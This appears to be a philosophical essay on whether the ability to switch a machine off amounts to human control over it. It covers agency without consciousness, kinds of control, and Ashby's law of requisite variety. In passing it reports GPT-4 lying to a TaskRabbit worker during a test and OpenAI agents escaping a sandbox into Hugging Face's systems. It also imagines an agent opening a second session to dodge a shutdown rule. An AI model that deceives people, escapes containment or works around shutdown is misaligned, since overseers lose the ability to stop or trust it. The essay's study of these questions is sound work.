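# Is a machine that can be switched off under human control?

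## The argument that an off-switch means control

An off-switch is any means a person can use to stop a machine. Examples include the red button on a factory lathe, the plug of a desktop computer, a command that ends a running program, and a company's ability to cut off the servers its software runs on. Laws and news reports often call it a kill switch, especially when the machine is an artificial intelligence (AI) system. The machine's operator is the person or organisation that can stop it.

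Many people think machines could never escape human control because they can be switched off. They reason that humans supply the electricity and write the programs, so humans can always stop the machine and are therefore in charge. The blog Conscious Entities reports an everyday version of this argument from the blogger's colleague, who said computers would never be dangerous because someone could pull out the plug if they "got cheeky". US President Donald Trump has offered much the same reassurance, saying of robots that people will "always have something to stop them". *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) sets his remark beside new warnings from AI researchers that their technology could destroy humanity.

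Written out, the switch argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A machine runs only on power that humans supply and by rules that humans write.
2. Whoever can withdraw the power or change the rules can stop the machine at will.
3. Whoever can stop a machine at will controls it.

So humans control machines.

Much of the argument's appeal is that it doesn't depend on how clever the machine is or whether the machine is conscious. If the argument works, it applies equally to a lathe and to a machine that outthinks its makers, and people can rely on it without understanding the machine.

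Premise 1 seems plainly true in a workshop. An electric lathe, which spins a piece of metal against a cutting tool, runs on current from a grid that people built and maintain. It cannot find its own energy, as an animal does when it forages. If the lathe is computer-controlled, somebody also wrote its list of tool movements, and a machinist can look up the line that made the tool move left. A desktop computer is more complicated, but it too draws current through a cable that its owner can unplug, and people wrote its programs.

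The lathe and the desktop computer both support premise 2. When the machinist hits the red button, the motor loses its current, the spindle stops, and no other lathe takes over the cut. The computer is the stronger example because pulling the plug works even when a program freezes and stops responding to the keyboard. The plug is an external control, a means of affecting a machine's behaviour that lies outside the machine and does not need its cooperation. People who study AI grant that such controls can be simple. In Hall's (2026) *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, says of shutting down a system locally: "You literally unplug a cable." He thinks that doing it globally would be almost impossible. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, told Hall that a factory has "one big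 switch" for all its machines, but that the equivalent for AI is more an aspiration than a reality.

Premise 3 usually goes undefended, probably because it hardly seems to be a separate claim when the machine is something like a lathe. A machinist can stop the cut at any moment, so it continues only with her permission, and being able to veto everything a machine does feels much like commanding it. But she can also set the spindle speed and the tool's path. Because she always has these other powers too, the lathe is a poor example for judging how much control the power to stop a machine gives on its own.

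The argument also has a gap between premises 1 and 2. Premise 1 is about who supplies the power and writes the rules, while premise 2 is about who can withdraw the power or change the rules. The argument works only if these are the same people and they can still act when they need to. This is true at the lathe. But someone who has charged a battery cannot take back the power by unplugging the charger, and the engineers who keep a power station running are rarely the people who would want a particular computer stopped.

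The phrase "at will" also raises a difficulty. Conscious Entities answers the colleague by asking what happens if the cheeky computer is running air traffic control. Someone could still unplug it, but people would then have to land the aircraft with pencil and paper. The blog replies that engineers can prepare simpler back-up systems and keep important tools available for manual use. That seems right, but it means that stopping a machine at will requires preparation as well as a switch.

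### Turing, Wiener and Samuel

The idea of keeping thinking machines subordinate by cutting their power dates back at least to Turing (1951), *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a radio talk by the British mathematician Alan Turing, whose work in the 1930s laid the theoretical basis for general-purpose computers. The BBC broadcast the talk on 15 May 1951 in its lecture series "Automatic Calculating Machines". The script survives, but there is no recording, according to The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook's *The Turing Test, 1950*.

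Turing spent most of the talk defending the view that it is "not altogether unreasonable to describe digital computers as brains". Near the end, he turned to the reasons why people dislike the idea of a thinking machine. Such a machine might think more intelligently than humans do, "and then where should we be?" He added that "even if we could" keep machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", humans would as a species "feel greatly humbled". To make this point about human pride, Turing granted for the sake of argument that cutting the power would work, but he did not argue whether it actually would.

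Later readers have taken more from Turing's sentence. In *The Off-Switch Game*, a mathematical study of when a machine would let a person switch it off, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) call switching a machine off "Turing's idea" and ask how hard it would be to carry out. They also call the ability to turn off a misbehaving AI system one of "the primary tools" for reducing the risk from it. They raise a good question that Turing left open, which is whether this tool would work on a machine cleverer than its operator.

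Another passage of *Can Digital Computers Think?* bears more directly on the switch argument, particularly on the rules in premise 1. In the nineteenth century, Ada Lovelace wrote that the mechanical computer Charles Babbage had designed "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". Turing agreed that this described how people used computers in 1951, when a mathematician planned every step of a calculation in advance. He also agreed that a machine can do only what people order it to do, unless it has a mechanical fault. But he denied that people must know what their orders will lead to, just as a gardener can grow a plant from seed without understanding germination. On Turing's account, humans can therefore write every rule a machine follows and still not know what it will do.

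Nine years later, Norbert Wiener entirely rejected nearly the same argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had written *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in living things and machines. He attributed to the man in the street the view that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put into it, and that a machine made by man therefore "must remain continually subject to man", open at any time to interference and to a change of policy.

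Wiener's main example was a program that played checkers. The simplest game-playing machine gives fixed numerical weights to such things as pieces won or lost and picks the move with the highest total. The learning machines Wiener described also went back over the record of past games, worked out which weighting would have best fitted the won games, and played on with the new one. After 10 to 20 hours they could beat the person who had programmed them, and Wiener concluded that they therefore "escape from the completely effective control of the man who has made them". He added that machines may act too fast for people to understand them in time to step in.

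The checkers example shows less about off-switches than Wiener's phrasing suggests. A program that beats its author at checkers still stops when the author cuts the power, so the example doesn't undermine premise 2. It does count against premise 3, because the author could have ended any game at any moment but did not choose the program's moves and could not have predicted them. If control includes having a say in what the machine does next, he had lost some of it even though he could still switch the machine off.

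Arthur Samuel replied to Wiener's article in the same journal, *Science*, on 16 September 1960. Samuel was an engineer at IBM and had written the checkers program that Wiener used as an example. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* prints excerpts from the reply, in which Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie: "it does not work by magic, it does not ...". He argued that, apart from occasional malfunctions, nothing comes out of a machine that was not put in. In his view, any intentions a machine seems to have are those of its programmer, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer laid down.

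Even if Samuel was right that machines have no will, I think this supports the switch argument less than it seems to, because an avalanche has no will either and nobody controls it.

Samuel described where a machine's behaviour comes from, but a person can be the source of something she cannot stop. He also concedes a good deal by allowing for "subsidiary intentions". A programmer who asks only for wins at checkers gets a machine that also tries to capture the opponent's pieces, and the same reasoning could lead a machine to aims that the programmer would not have approved.

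Samuel (1962) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* that AI is "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and he still held that view nearly two decades later. In comments on an older paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later worries "an almost paranoid obsession". He drew support from Wiener's own view in 1952 that the dangers of the machine were "not those of an independent will" but those of human stupidity in material form. Wiener had based that judgement on how simple computers were compared with the brain. Samuel admitted that they had since become far more complex, but he declared the conclusion "still valid" and pointed out that Wiener's fears had so far proved largely unjustified. That was a fair assessment of the computers of 1981, but it gives little reason to expect the same of every later machine.

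The position still has defenders. The Indian Express' *AI kill switch* (2026) reports that Gary McGraw, a security researcher, thinks companies mislead the public when they describe their models as escaping or lying, because any harm results from how humans built and deployed them. When OpenAI's agents recently got past their intended controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, he blamed a "very badly engineered" sandbox, the sealed-off environment that should have contained the agents. He may well be right about who is at fault, but if the people who built the sandbox did not know that it leaked, they were not in control of what went on inside it.

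### What there is to switch off in an AI system

A lathe is one object in one place. The AI systems in these disputes are harder to identify as a single object, so "stop the machine" can mean several things.

A trained AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, by doing arithmetic with a very large set of stored numbers called weights. Developers write a training procedure that repeatedly runs the model on examples, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to narrow the gap. Premise 1 therefore applies only loosely to a trained model, because humans write the training procedure and the software around the model but produce the weights only indirectly. Unlike the machinist, who can find the line that moved the tool, a developer who opens the file of weights will not find a line that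 explains a given answer.

A model's weights are stored in a file that survives a loss of power and that people can copy. Each running copy of the model is called an instance, and a company can run thousands of instances from the same weights at once. Cutting the power to a computer ends the instances on it, but the operator, or anyone else with the file and a suitable computer, can then start another.

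A model that only answers questions affects the world through the people who read the answers, but an AI agent can act more directly. Developers build an agent by connecting a model to tools, which are other pieces of software such as a web browser, an email account or a program that carries out typed commands. The connecting software gives the model a task and a list of the tools. The model outputs the name of a tool and instructions for using it, and the software carries them out and returns the result to the model as new input. This repeats until the task is complete or something interrupts it, without a person having to approve each step. Philosophers and engineers often use "agent" more broadly, to mean any system that chooses actions by their expected effects on a goal, whether or not it is conscious.

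For an AI agent, the off-switch is primarily a way of breaking this cycle. In NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?*, Nicolas Papernot, a computer security specialist at the University of Toronto, defines a kill switch as the ability to interrupt an agent's action. He says whoever deployed the agent can do this by denying it computing power. Commercial products offer finer-grained switches. Scribner describes one from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. Halting any of these leaves the model's weights in place.

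Papernot's harder case is an AI system used to spread a worm, a malicious program that copies itself from one computer to the next. Someone would then have to interrupt all the copies at the same time, device by device. Hussein Abbass, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, makes a similar distinction. He considers an emergency shutdown "theoretically and practically possible" for a centralised system entirely under its operator's control, but thinks stopping everything would be much harder where AI programs have permission to act on other software, files and machines. Abbass's centralised system is about as close as AI comes to the lathe, and premise 2 looks sound for it, at least as long as nothing in the system interferes with the switch.

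Premise 1 raises the question of whether something that runs on power and rules supplied by humans, and has no consciousness, can still pursue goals. Premise 2 depends on how a power cut or a new software rule affects a running system, how much of the system keeps working when one part fails, whether a capable machine has reason to leave its switch alone, and whether people would notice trouble and act in time. Premise 3 depends on what "control" means. The conclusion refers to "humans" in general, but whether it holds depends on which humans hold the switch and who may order them to use it.

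## Agency without consciousness

Whether a machine that feels nothing could still want something, and so interfere with its off switch, depends on what it takes to act. Several philosophers have defined agency without mentioning experience, and their definitions give different answers for simple machines. This section applies them to a thermostat, a chess program and an AI agent that somebody has asked to book the cheapest train from Leeds to London on Friday. The AI agent has to search timetables, compare fares, fill in forms and deal with whatever goes wrong.

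### Definitions that leave experience out

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the most permissive definition of agency. It is often quicker to predict what a thing will do by crediting it with beliefs and desires, and asking what would be sensible given those, than by working out its physics. Dennett called this taking the intentional stance. For him, anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way simply is an intentional system (quoted in Christian List's *Can AI systems have free will?*, 2024).

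The thermostat barely passes. It "believes" the room is too cold, "wants" it at 20 degrees, and turns the heating on, but a plumber could predict this from the wiring, and there is nothing else to predict. The chess program passes easily. Nobody playing against it can follow its arithmetic, yet a decent player knows it will take an undefended queen. The intentional stance is close to indispensable for the train-booking agent. Anyone who knows its task can predict that it will try another website if the first one is down, but nobody at present could predict this from its weights.

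*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) also defines agency without reference to beliefs or desires. It requires interactivity (a system changes state in response to a stimulus), autonomy (it can also change state without one) and adaptability (it can change the rules by which its state changes). An ordinary thermostat is only interactive, because it just reacts to temperature. A chess program has some autonomy, because it goes on calculating between its opponent's moves, but it does not adapt if its programmers fixed how it scores positions. The checkers programs that worried Wiener did adapt, because they revised their own scoring.

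For Floridi and Sanders, the answer also depends on the level of abstraction, meaning which features of the system an observer looks at. One example is a machine, described by Donald Michie in 1961, that learned noughts and crosses with matchboxes and beads. Each of some 300 boxes stood for a position, and the coloured beads inside stood for possible moves. To make a move, the operator drew a bead at random from the box for the current position. After a loss, he removed a bead for the move played from each box he had used, and after a win he added more beads for the moves played, until the machine stopped losing. An observer who watches only the games sees the machine change how it plays, while one who watches the boxes sees a fixed rule for adding and removing beads, and no adaptability.

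The train-booking agent is much the same. A user sees it give up on a website that keeps failing and try another approach. An engineer sees weights that usually stay fixed during the task, and the same arithmetic running over a growing record of what has happened so far. Whether something is an agent can depend on who is looking, even when it is a person. A neuroscientist who looked only at nerve cells wouldn't find a person's decisions either, and anyone who needs to stop a machine has to deal with what it does.

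List sets stricter conditions, which he presents as a test for free will. The system must act on goals, using something like beliefs and desires; it must have alternatives to choose from; and its beliefs and desires must make the difference to its actions. He checks the last condition with two counterfactuals: without the intention, the action would not happen, and with the same intention in slightly different circumstances, it still would. A competent train-booking agent meets both. It books a different train if the user asks for Saturday instead of Friday, but still books the Friday train if only the website's layout changes.

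A critic may object that a computer running a fixed program has no alternatives, because its exact state determines what it does next. List replies that we should hold fixed the system's beliefs and goals instead. Many different exact states fit the same beliefs and goals, and they can lead to different actions. So the system can have alternatives at the level of goals even if it has none at the level of circuits. Not everyone will accept this as real freedom, but economists and political scientists assume no more than this when they explain why people buy or vote as they do.

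List does not attribute free will to the thermostat or the chess computer. He thinks a description in terms of choice has to explain more than the alternatives, and a rule that assigns a next position to every position on the board describes a chess computer just as well. His verdict on chess is shaky, because nobody could write that rule out position by position, and he notes that defining it through the program's objective function arguably reintroduces choice. He also says that when a system is so complex that other explanations are practically infeasible, the case for treating it as a choice-making agent is as good as it is for humans. By that standard, a strong chess program is at least a borderline case, and the case for the train-booking agent is stronger.

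The remaining doubt about the AI agent is whether it has anything that should be called a belief. A language model may answer the same question differently depending on how a user words it, and critics have called such models "stochastic parrots" whose output merely fits the statistics of their input. List cites Levinstein and Herrmann, who reply that accurate internal representations could well help a model predict text, so whether it has them is largely an empirical question. He also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual units in language models that reliably encode places and times. This finding does not show that a model has stable beliefs about its own situation, but researchers can look for those too without first settling whether the model is conscious.

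List holds that consciousness is neither necessary nor sufficient for free will in his sense, because a being with no experiences could meet all his conditions and a being that only had experiences passively could meet none. He grants that the two may well go together in people and complex animals, and that some philosophers think nothing could have real goals without consciousness. If those philosophers are right, the train-booking agent has no real goal, but it will still try the second website.

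### Wolf's android and the start button

The opposing view starts with what causes a machine's behaviour. *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* sets out the common principle that a thing has not freely chosen its behaviour if something else directly causes that behaviour.

Wolf (1981), in *The Importance of Free Will*, imagined an android that looks and behaves exactly like a human being, but whose programmer dictates its every thought and choice, if need be from moment to moment. She compared it to a person whose thoughts and movements a magician completely controls. Wolf thought it would be irrational to resent the android or feel grateful to it, as people do toward one another. In her view, the right attitude is the one a mechanic takes toward a car, because the android is "only a vehicle for carrying out the plans" of its programmer.

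*Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency* replies that this android is really a remotely operated vehicle, like the ones people steer around the ocean floor. Moment-to-moment instructions require somebody who sees what the android sees and decides what it does next, so all the agency is the operator's. Nobody decides for the train-booking agent which website to try next, so Wolf's example on its own doesn't apply to it.

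The same essay then offers a stronger argument. Ted, a paranoid survivalist, rigs his gun with strings and pulleys so that it fires at whoever opens his door. In a second version, he builds a robot that patrols his house and yard and compares faces with a database of friends. It adds anyone it sees Ted talking to calmly at the door and treats everybody else as a foe. When the regular postman falls ill, the robot kills the substitute. People would send Ted to a psychiatric hospital, not either device, and would scrap the robot to prevent more deaths. The essay concludes that no machine can be an agent, because agents need original agency and a designed and programmed thing has only derived agency. On this view, learning makes no difference, because a trained machine derives its agency from whoever rewarded it. *Machine Intentions* (Berkich, 2018) reports that philosophical sceptics about robotics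 are also puzzled by the assumption that a robot can act of its own accord, and ask why anyone should believe this of a mere artefact.

This is Samuel's answer to Wiener with more careful premises. The verdict on Ted seems right, but it is about blame. Floridi and Sanders deliberately separate agency from responsibility, so that a machine can do harm as an agent while people answer for it. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) raises the fair question of how long people should go on answering for programs that change their own programming. The claim that origins decide agency is harder to defend. Parents and teachers reward and punish children for years to give them particular aims, and nobody concludes that those children aren't acting when they pursue these aims as adults. A defender could answer that children have some aims of their own to begin with, which is perhaps true but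 wouldn't help anyone predict what Ted's robot will do next.

In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) bases his argument on how machines start. He imagines a fully automated car factory that does nothing until a person presses a start button. Production normally goes to plan, but one day the robots detect a missing part and, without being told to, redesign the car around a makeshift replacement. Calderonio argues that the robots executed a program that included the ability to adapt, and did not decide anything. In his view, nothing an AI system does counts as action.

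Calderonio has in mind a 2023 test in which the Alignment Research Center, a research group, gave OpenAI's model GPT-4 access to a server and a web browser and set it the goal of gaining power and becoming hard to shut down. When the model encountered a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, it messaged a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit for help. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and it claimed to have a vision impairment. The testers had given it hints both when it sought help and when it answered the worker. Calderonio regards the lie as a further step in executing human input.

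Calderonio anticipates several replies. People respond to triggers too, such as alarm clocks, but a person can ignore the alarm and stay in bed, and an organism will act even if nothing sets it off. He thinks a program can't ignore a trigger or act without one. If a programmer adds a rule that lets it refuse some commands, the refusal, in his view, expresses the programmer's will. Children outgrow their parents' control, but he thinks an AI system will always need somebody to activate it, however capable it becomes.

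A system's need for someone to start it limits its agency less than has been claimed. List compares systems that wait for a prompt to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant. He also imagines a military drone assigned to watch a coastline for a long period and respond to threats nobody defined in advance. Whoever launches the drone decides that it will fly, but does not choose how it responds to each boat.

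The answer that a machine is executing its program when it refuses has a different fault. The same could be said of anything the machine does, including obeying, so nothing a machine did could ever count as action. The answer also fits trained models badly, because nobody wrote the rule by which such a model refuses, and it may refuse requests that its developers wanted it to accept.

Calderonio also suggests that GPT-4 failed to copy itself or become hard to shut down because only living things have shown true agency. One early model's failure is weak evidence for that. OpenAI's later agents, which nobody thinks are alive, got past their intended controls and into Hugging Face's systems.

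More importantly for the switch argument, once the robots in Calderonio's factory start, they cannot stop until they have finished the car or failed to. Calderonio describes a control relationship that persists after activation, but the person at his factory has no off-switch. She may well be responsible for the car even though she can no longer prevent the robots from building it.

### Whether a switch rules out agency

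Something can be an agent even if people can switch it off. An anaesthetist can quickly stop a patient from doing anything, yet the patient was an agent when she walked into the hospital and will be one when she goes home. She also depends on food and air, but these are enabling conditions, which she needs in order to do anything and which don't determine what she does next week. So the fact that people can switch off a machine doesn't show that it is not an agent, as some people would argue.

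The comparison with anaesthesia isn't perfect. Patients usually consent, and they wake up when the drug wears off, while a computer stays off until someone or something turns it on. But a bear doesn't consent to being shot with a vet's tranquilliser dart, and it was still hunting before the dart hit. If a patient needed a second injection to wake up, she would depend more on the hospital, but what she did before the operation would be the same.

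A more serious difference is that anaesthesia also takes away consciousness, so someone could hold that a person under anaesthesia loses agency only because they lose consciousness. One of List's examples of a person without free will is a sleepwalker, which fits this view. But this is an argument that agency requires consciousness, and whether a machine can be switched off is irrelevant to it. If it works, it works equally well against a machine that nobody can switch off.

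In *Autonomy*, Wheeler treats autonomy as control over oneself, which comes in degrees. Drawing on Margaret Boden, he looks at how far a system's history has shaped the mechanisms behind its behaviour, how far those mechanisms arose without outside design, and how far the system can examine and change them. None of these criteria depends on whether someone else can switch the system off. Wheeler adds that an outsider can sometimes control a self-controlling system by arranging the circumstances it responds to, without undermining its claim to autonomy. Something that can't be switched off, such as the tide, isn't necessarily an agent either.

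A machine with a working off switch may therefore still be an agent, and it can obstruct a shutdown without minding being shut down. Suppose the company that runs the train-booking agent ends every session after an hour. If the agent has information about that rule, the same search that led it from a dead website to a working one could lead it to open a second session before the hour is up, because it can't book the train if it is cut off first. The agent doesn't need to feel anything to do this, though the example leaves open whether capable machines generally have reason to act this way.

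Ted's robot needs even less to resist being switched off. It has no representation of a shutdown, and nobody gave it the aim of staying on. But a police officer who crosses the yard to disable it is not in its database of friends, so the robot would treat the officer like any other stranger.

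## What control is, and how much of it a switch gives

The third premise of the switch argument is that whoever can stop a machine at will controls it. Dennett's definition of control in *Elbow Room* (1984), his book on free will, makes this premise fairly easy to test. On his account, A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. Without the restriction to normal states, nobody would control anything. A driver controls her car even though she can't make it fly, because cars don't normally fly. But if she wants it to turn left and can't make it turn, then to that extent she doesn't control it.

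One can control B in this sense without controlling every force that acts on it. Wheeler, discussing Dennett's book, gives the example of a footballer who uses the wind to score from a free kick. He controls the kick although he doesn't control the wind. But causing what B does is not enough to control it. Dennett (2019) separates causation from control with the examples of remote control and ballistic trajectories. A gunner causes a shell to land where it does but can't correct its path after firing, whereas the pilot of a remote-controlled aircraft can still steer it in flight.

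An off-switch gives much less control than the pilot has. Suppose a lathe has twelve spindle speeds and can turn in either direction, so it has 25 states, including standstill. The machinist can put it in any of them, while a visitor who can reach only the red button can only stop it. The visitor gains a little more control by choosing when to press the button, just as a passenger with a stop button can halt a lift when it reaches the third floor. But he can choose only from states that the machine passes through anyway.

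Standstill may well be the lathe's most important state. Factories fit red buttons because a stationary spindle can't drag anyone in by the sleeve, and during an accident the one state the visitor can bring about matters more than the other 24. That is an excellent reason to have the button, but being able to stop the lathe doesn't mean that the visitor controls it.

### Stopping without steering

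Stopping a machine ends its activity, while steering it determines which of its possible actions it takes. A machinist does both, so the difference is clearer in a case where someone has only the power to stop. If a novelist who can't breathe unaided works on her book while on a ventilator, the night nurse could end everything she does by switching it off. That is about as complete a power to stop someone as anybody could have, but it doesn't give him control over what she writes, because the ventilator keeps her alive whichever plot she chooses.

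An employer who can only dismiss people has rather more control than the nurse. Suppose a restaurant owner signs a contract that lets the chef decide the menu, the suppliers and the opening hours, and leaves him only the right to dismiss her. He can't tell her to serve fish on Fridays, and if he dismisses her, he has no one to cook. But he could keep hiring and dismissing chefs until one chooses to serve fish on Fridays. A chef who wants to keep her job may also find out what he wants and cook it. The owner can therefore steer the menu to some extent, but only because other chefs are available and because this one wants to stay.

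Most employers can also give instructions, which needn't be detailed. In *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017), the Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene describes a robot that walks on legs. The person in charge has chosen to let the robot decide where each foot lands, as long as that doesn't conflict with a higher-level command. Greene is more worried about open-ended tasks. A boss who tells someone to solve a problem doesn't usually add that they mustn't murder anybody or spend all the company's money on it.

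A person can steer a machine while leaving most of its decisions to it, just as a boss who forgot to tell an employee about the budget can still mention it tomorrow. Someone with only an off-switch can't add the missing instruction and can only end the work.

### The driving instructor

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza distinguish two kinds of control that usually go together. Fischer (1997), in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, explains them with a car. A driver who turns the wheel and takes the car to the right has guidance control. If she could have taken it to the left instead, she also has regulative control, which requires real alternatives. Fischer then imagines that, unknown to the driver, the steering has a fault that would send the car to the right if she tried to go anywhere else. She wants to go right, and the steering works normally. She still has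 guidance control, because she guides the car just as she did in the first case, but she lacks regulative control.

In a footnote, Fischer replaces the fault with an instructor in a car with dual controls. The learner steers right. If the learner had shown any inclination to go elsewhere, the instructor would have made the car go right. The instructor never has to do anything, so the learner does all the guiding.

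Fischer's instructor can steer, but instructors with real dual controls often can't. The driving school PassMeFast describes dual controls as extra pedals on the passenger's side that let the instructor stop the car, and says they keep the instructor "in control of the vehicle at all times". This is an everyday use of premise 3. With only the pedals, an instructor can stop the car or let it go where the learner takes it. That is regulative control over whether the car moves, but no control over where it goes. Instructors get the rest of their control by talking to the learner, and without that they would struggle to get a learner to the test centre.

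Fischer and Ravizza introduced the distinction to explain moral responsibility, so applying it to operators and machines stretches it somewhat. They hold that people can be responsible for an action even if they could not have done otherwise. In their view, responsibility requires guidance control, meaning that the action comes from a mechanism that is the person's own and responds to reasons.

Fischer (1999), in *Responsibility and Self-Expression*, gives the example of Jones, who thinks hard in the voting booth and votes for Gore. He doesn't know that a neurosurgeon has put a device in his brain that would have made him vote for Gore if he had been about to choose Bush. The device only monitors him, and Fischer concludes that Jones votes freely and is responsible for his vote.

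The neurosurgeon has more power than any off-switch gives, because he can make Jones vote for Gore, whereas an off-switch could only keep Jones from voting. In Dennett's sense, which concerns what A can do, the surgeon may have a good deal of control over the vote, though he leaves all the guiding to Jones. So we can't object to premise 3 that operators rarely use their switches, but we can object that a switch does so little when they use it.

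### Meaningful human control

Many governments and campaigners have asked for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define the phrase. They started from guidance control and treated the machine as part of the mechanism through which people act.

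On their account, a person can be part of the process and still lack meaningful control. She may be able to affect only the parts that matter least, or she may have too little information, for example if her job is to press a button whenever a light comes on. Even someone who makes a substantial difference may lack meaningful control if she can't respond properly in the circumstances or doesn't know what the system can do.

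Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of human beings and to the relevant facts around it, however many devices lie between a person and the result. Whether a system meets this condition depends on what it would do in other circumstances. They describe an image classifier that correctly told photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by detecting snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a weapon that has so far hit only soldiers fails the tracking condition if it would also have hit children standing in the same place.

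Tracing requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand what it can do and to appreciate her own moral responsibility for it. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, discusses the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018. To satisfy the tracing condition, the responsible person would have needed suitable training and a system that made it feasible to act on that responsibility. Just picking the test driver or a software engineer to take the blame would not be enough.

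An off-switch on its own satisfies neither condition. It can help with tracking, because this framework treats the people as part of the system along with the machine. If an operator sees children near a target and stops the attack, the system as a whole has responded to a moral reason. But the switch lets the operator act only on reasons to stop. If a self-driving car ought to pull over to let an ambulance through, stopping it in the middle of the road makes things worse. The switch doesn't ensure tracing either, because a technician who can cut the power to a data centre may know nothing about the models running there.

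*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that the framework bases control less on a causal connection than on how well a system's behaviour varies with its controllers' reasons and intentions. A machine that nobody could stop might then meet both conditions, if it responded to the right reasons and somebody understood it and took responsibility. This is a difficulty for the framework, because "well behaved" describes such a machine more naturally than "controlled", and its designers would still want a switch in case it stopped responding properly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could accept this, because they present their conditions as necessary and allow that others may be needed too.

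Kozlovski also objects that reasons do not always favour a single action. Two job applicants may have such different strengths that neither is the better choice overall. A hiring system can't then find the answer by tracking reasons, so somebody has to choose. Dennett's definition handles such cases better because it refers to what A wants and doesn't require A to have decisive reasons for wanting it.

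### How much a choice between two responses can do

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby worked out a limit on what a controller with few responses can achieve. He called it the law of requisite variety, where variety means the number of different possibilities. He presented it to a general scientific audience in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956).

Suppose a conveyor belt delivers pieces of metal to a press. Each piece arrives a whole number of millimetres out of line, from 0 to 7, and all eight errors are equally likely. A regulator measures each piece. It leaves pieces that are 0 to 3 millimetres out where they are and pushes the others back by 4 millimetres, so that they also end up 0 to 3 millimetres out. This reduces the eight possible errors to four, and no other way of using these two responses would leave fewer.

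The general argument, as *Ashby Ch 11* sets it out, uses a table with a row for each disturbance and a column for each response, in which each entry is the outcome. The law assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column. In other words, if the regulator keeps doing the same thing, different disturbances have different results. To get the same outcome in every row, the regulator therefore has to use a new column each time, and it soon runs out. With r rows and c columns, at least r/c different outcomes remain. In logarithms, this becomes:

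log₂(outcomes) ≥ log₂(disturbances) − log₂(responses)

Two responses can reduce the uncertainty by at most one bit. For the press, that leaves at least 3 − 1 = 2 bits, or four outcomes. A regulator needs eight responses, one for each error, to bring every piece exactly into line.

The example also assumes that the regulator measures the error before it responds and that it responds only once. If it couldn't measure the pieces, it would do worse. The counts convert to bits of uncertainty this way only if the errors are equally likely. If 99 pieces in 100 arrived in line, there would be far less than three bits of uncertainty to remove.

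An ordinary off-switch breaks the assumption about columns, which works in the switch's favour. Suppose the regulator can't move the pieces but can stop the press. Stopping has the same outcome for all eight errors, because the press makes no part. If the regulator lets the press run only when a piece is in line, there are two possible outcomes, a good part or no part, compared with the four it got by pushing. But seven pieces out of eight never become parts, so a switch can be very good at preventing bad outcomes and still be a poor way to get a particular good one.

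The advantage also disappears if the result of stopping depends on the situation. Switching off an air traffic control computer has one result when the sky is empty and another when forty aircraft are waiting to land. Different disturbances then lead to different results even when the operator always stops the machine, so Ashby's limit applies again.

Repeated use makes a bigger difference. Suppose the regulator can push a piece by only 1 millimetre, but can do this as often as necessary before the press comes down. It can then bring any piece into line with at most seven pushes. Over n rounds, a choice between two responses allows 2ⁿ different sequences, but these help only if they have different effects. Three rounds allow eight sequences, as many as there are errors, but these sequences can move the piece only 0, 1, 2 or 3 millimetres, so the regulator needs more rounds. A thermostat likewise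 can only turn the heating on or off, but by doing so repeatedly it keeps the room close to 20 degrees.

The thermostat's heater does the same thing every time it comes on. An AI agent may behave differently each time it is switched back on, but its operator may still be able to steer it by trial and error. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* questions Ashby's idea that only variety can destroy variety, partly because buffering can reduce variety without any matching response. It gives the example of a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movement, which is normally enough for it to find food and avoid poisons in a complicated environment. An operator could similarly stop every run that starts badly, begin another, and let a good one finish. If each run independently has a one-in-eight chance of being acceptable, this takes eight attempts on average.

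Stopping and restarting an agent until it does what the operator wants works only if the agent behaves differently from one run to the next and the operator recognises a bad run before it does harm that stopping can't undo. For example, she can discard bad drafts of a letter, but only before the agent sends them. A developer can usually do better by adjusting the model's weights after each bad run. In that case the adjustments steer the model, and the off-switch only provides an opportunity to make them.

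### A power that nobody uses

The best defence of premise 3 comes from political philosophy. In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argued that one person dominates another if she can interfere in the other's choices at will, without having to consider the other's interests, even if she never interferes. His example is a slave with a kind master. The master may let him do as he pleases for his whole life, but the slave does everything with the master's permission. A prudent slave will watch the master's moods, flatter him, and avoid things he might dislike. Someone who looked only for actual interference would think the slave was free.

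On this view, an operator has power over a machine even if nobody has ever pressed its off-switch. The defence also partly answers the ventilator case. If the nurse tells the novelist that he'll turn off the ventilator unless the heroine marries, the novelist will very probably write the marriage. His power to stop her then lets him steer what she writes, and he may never have to touch the ventilator.

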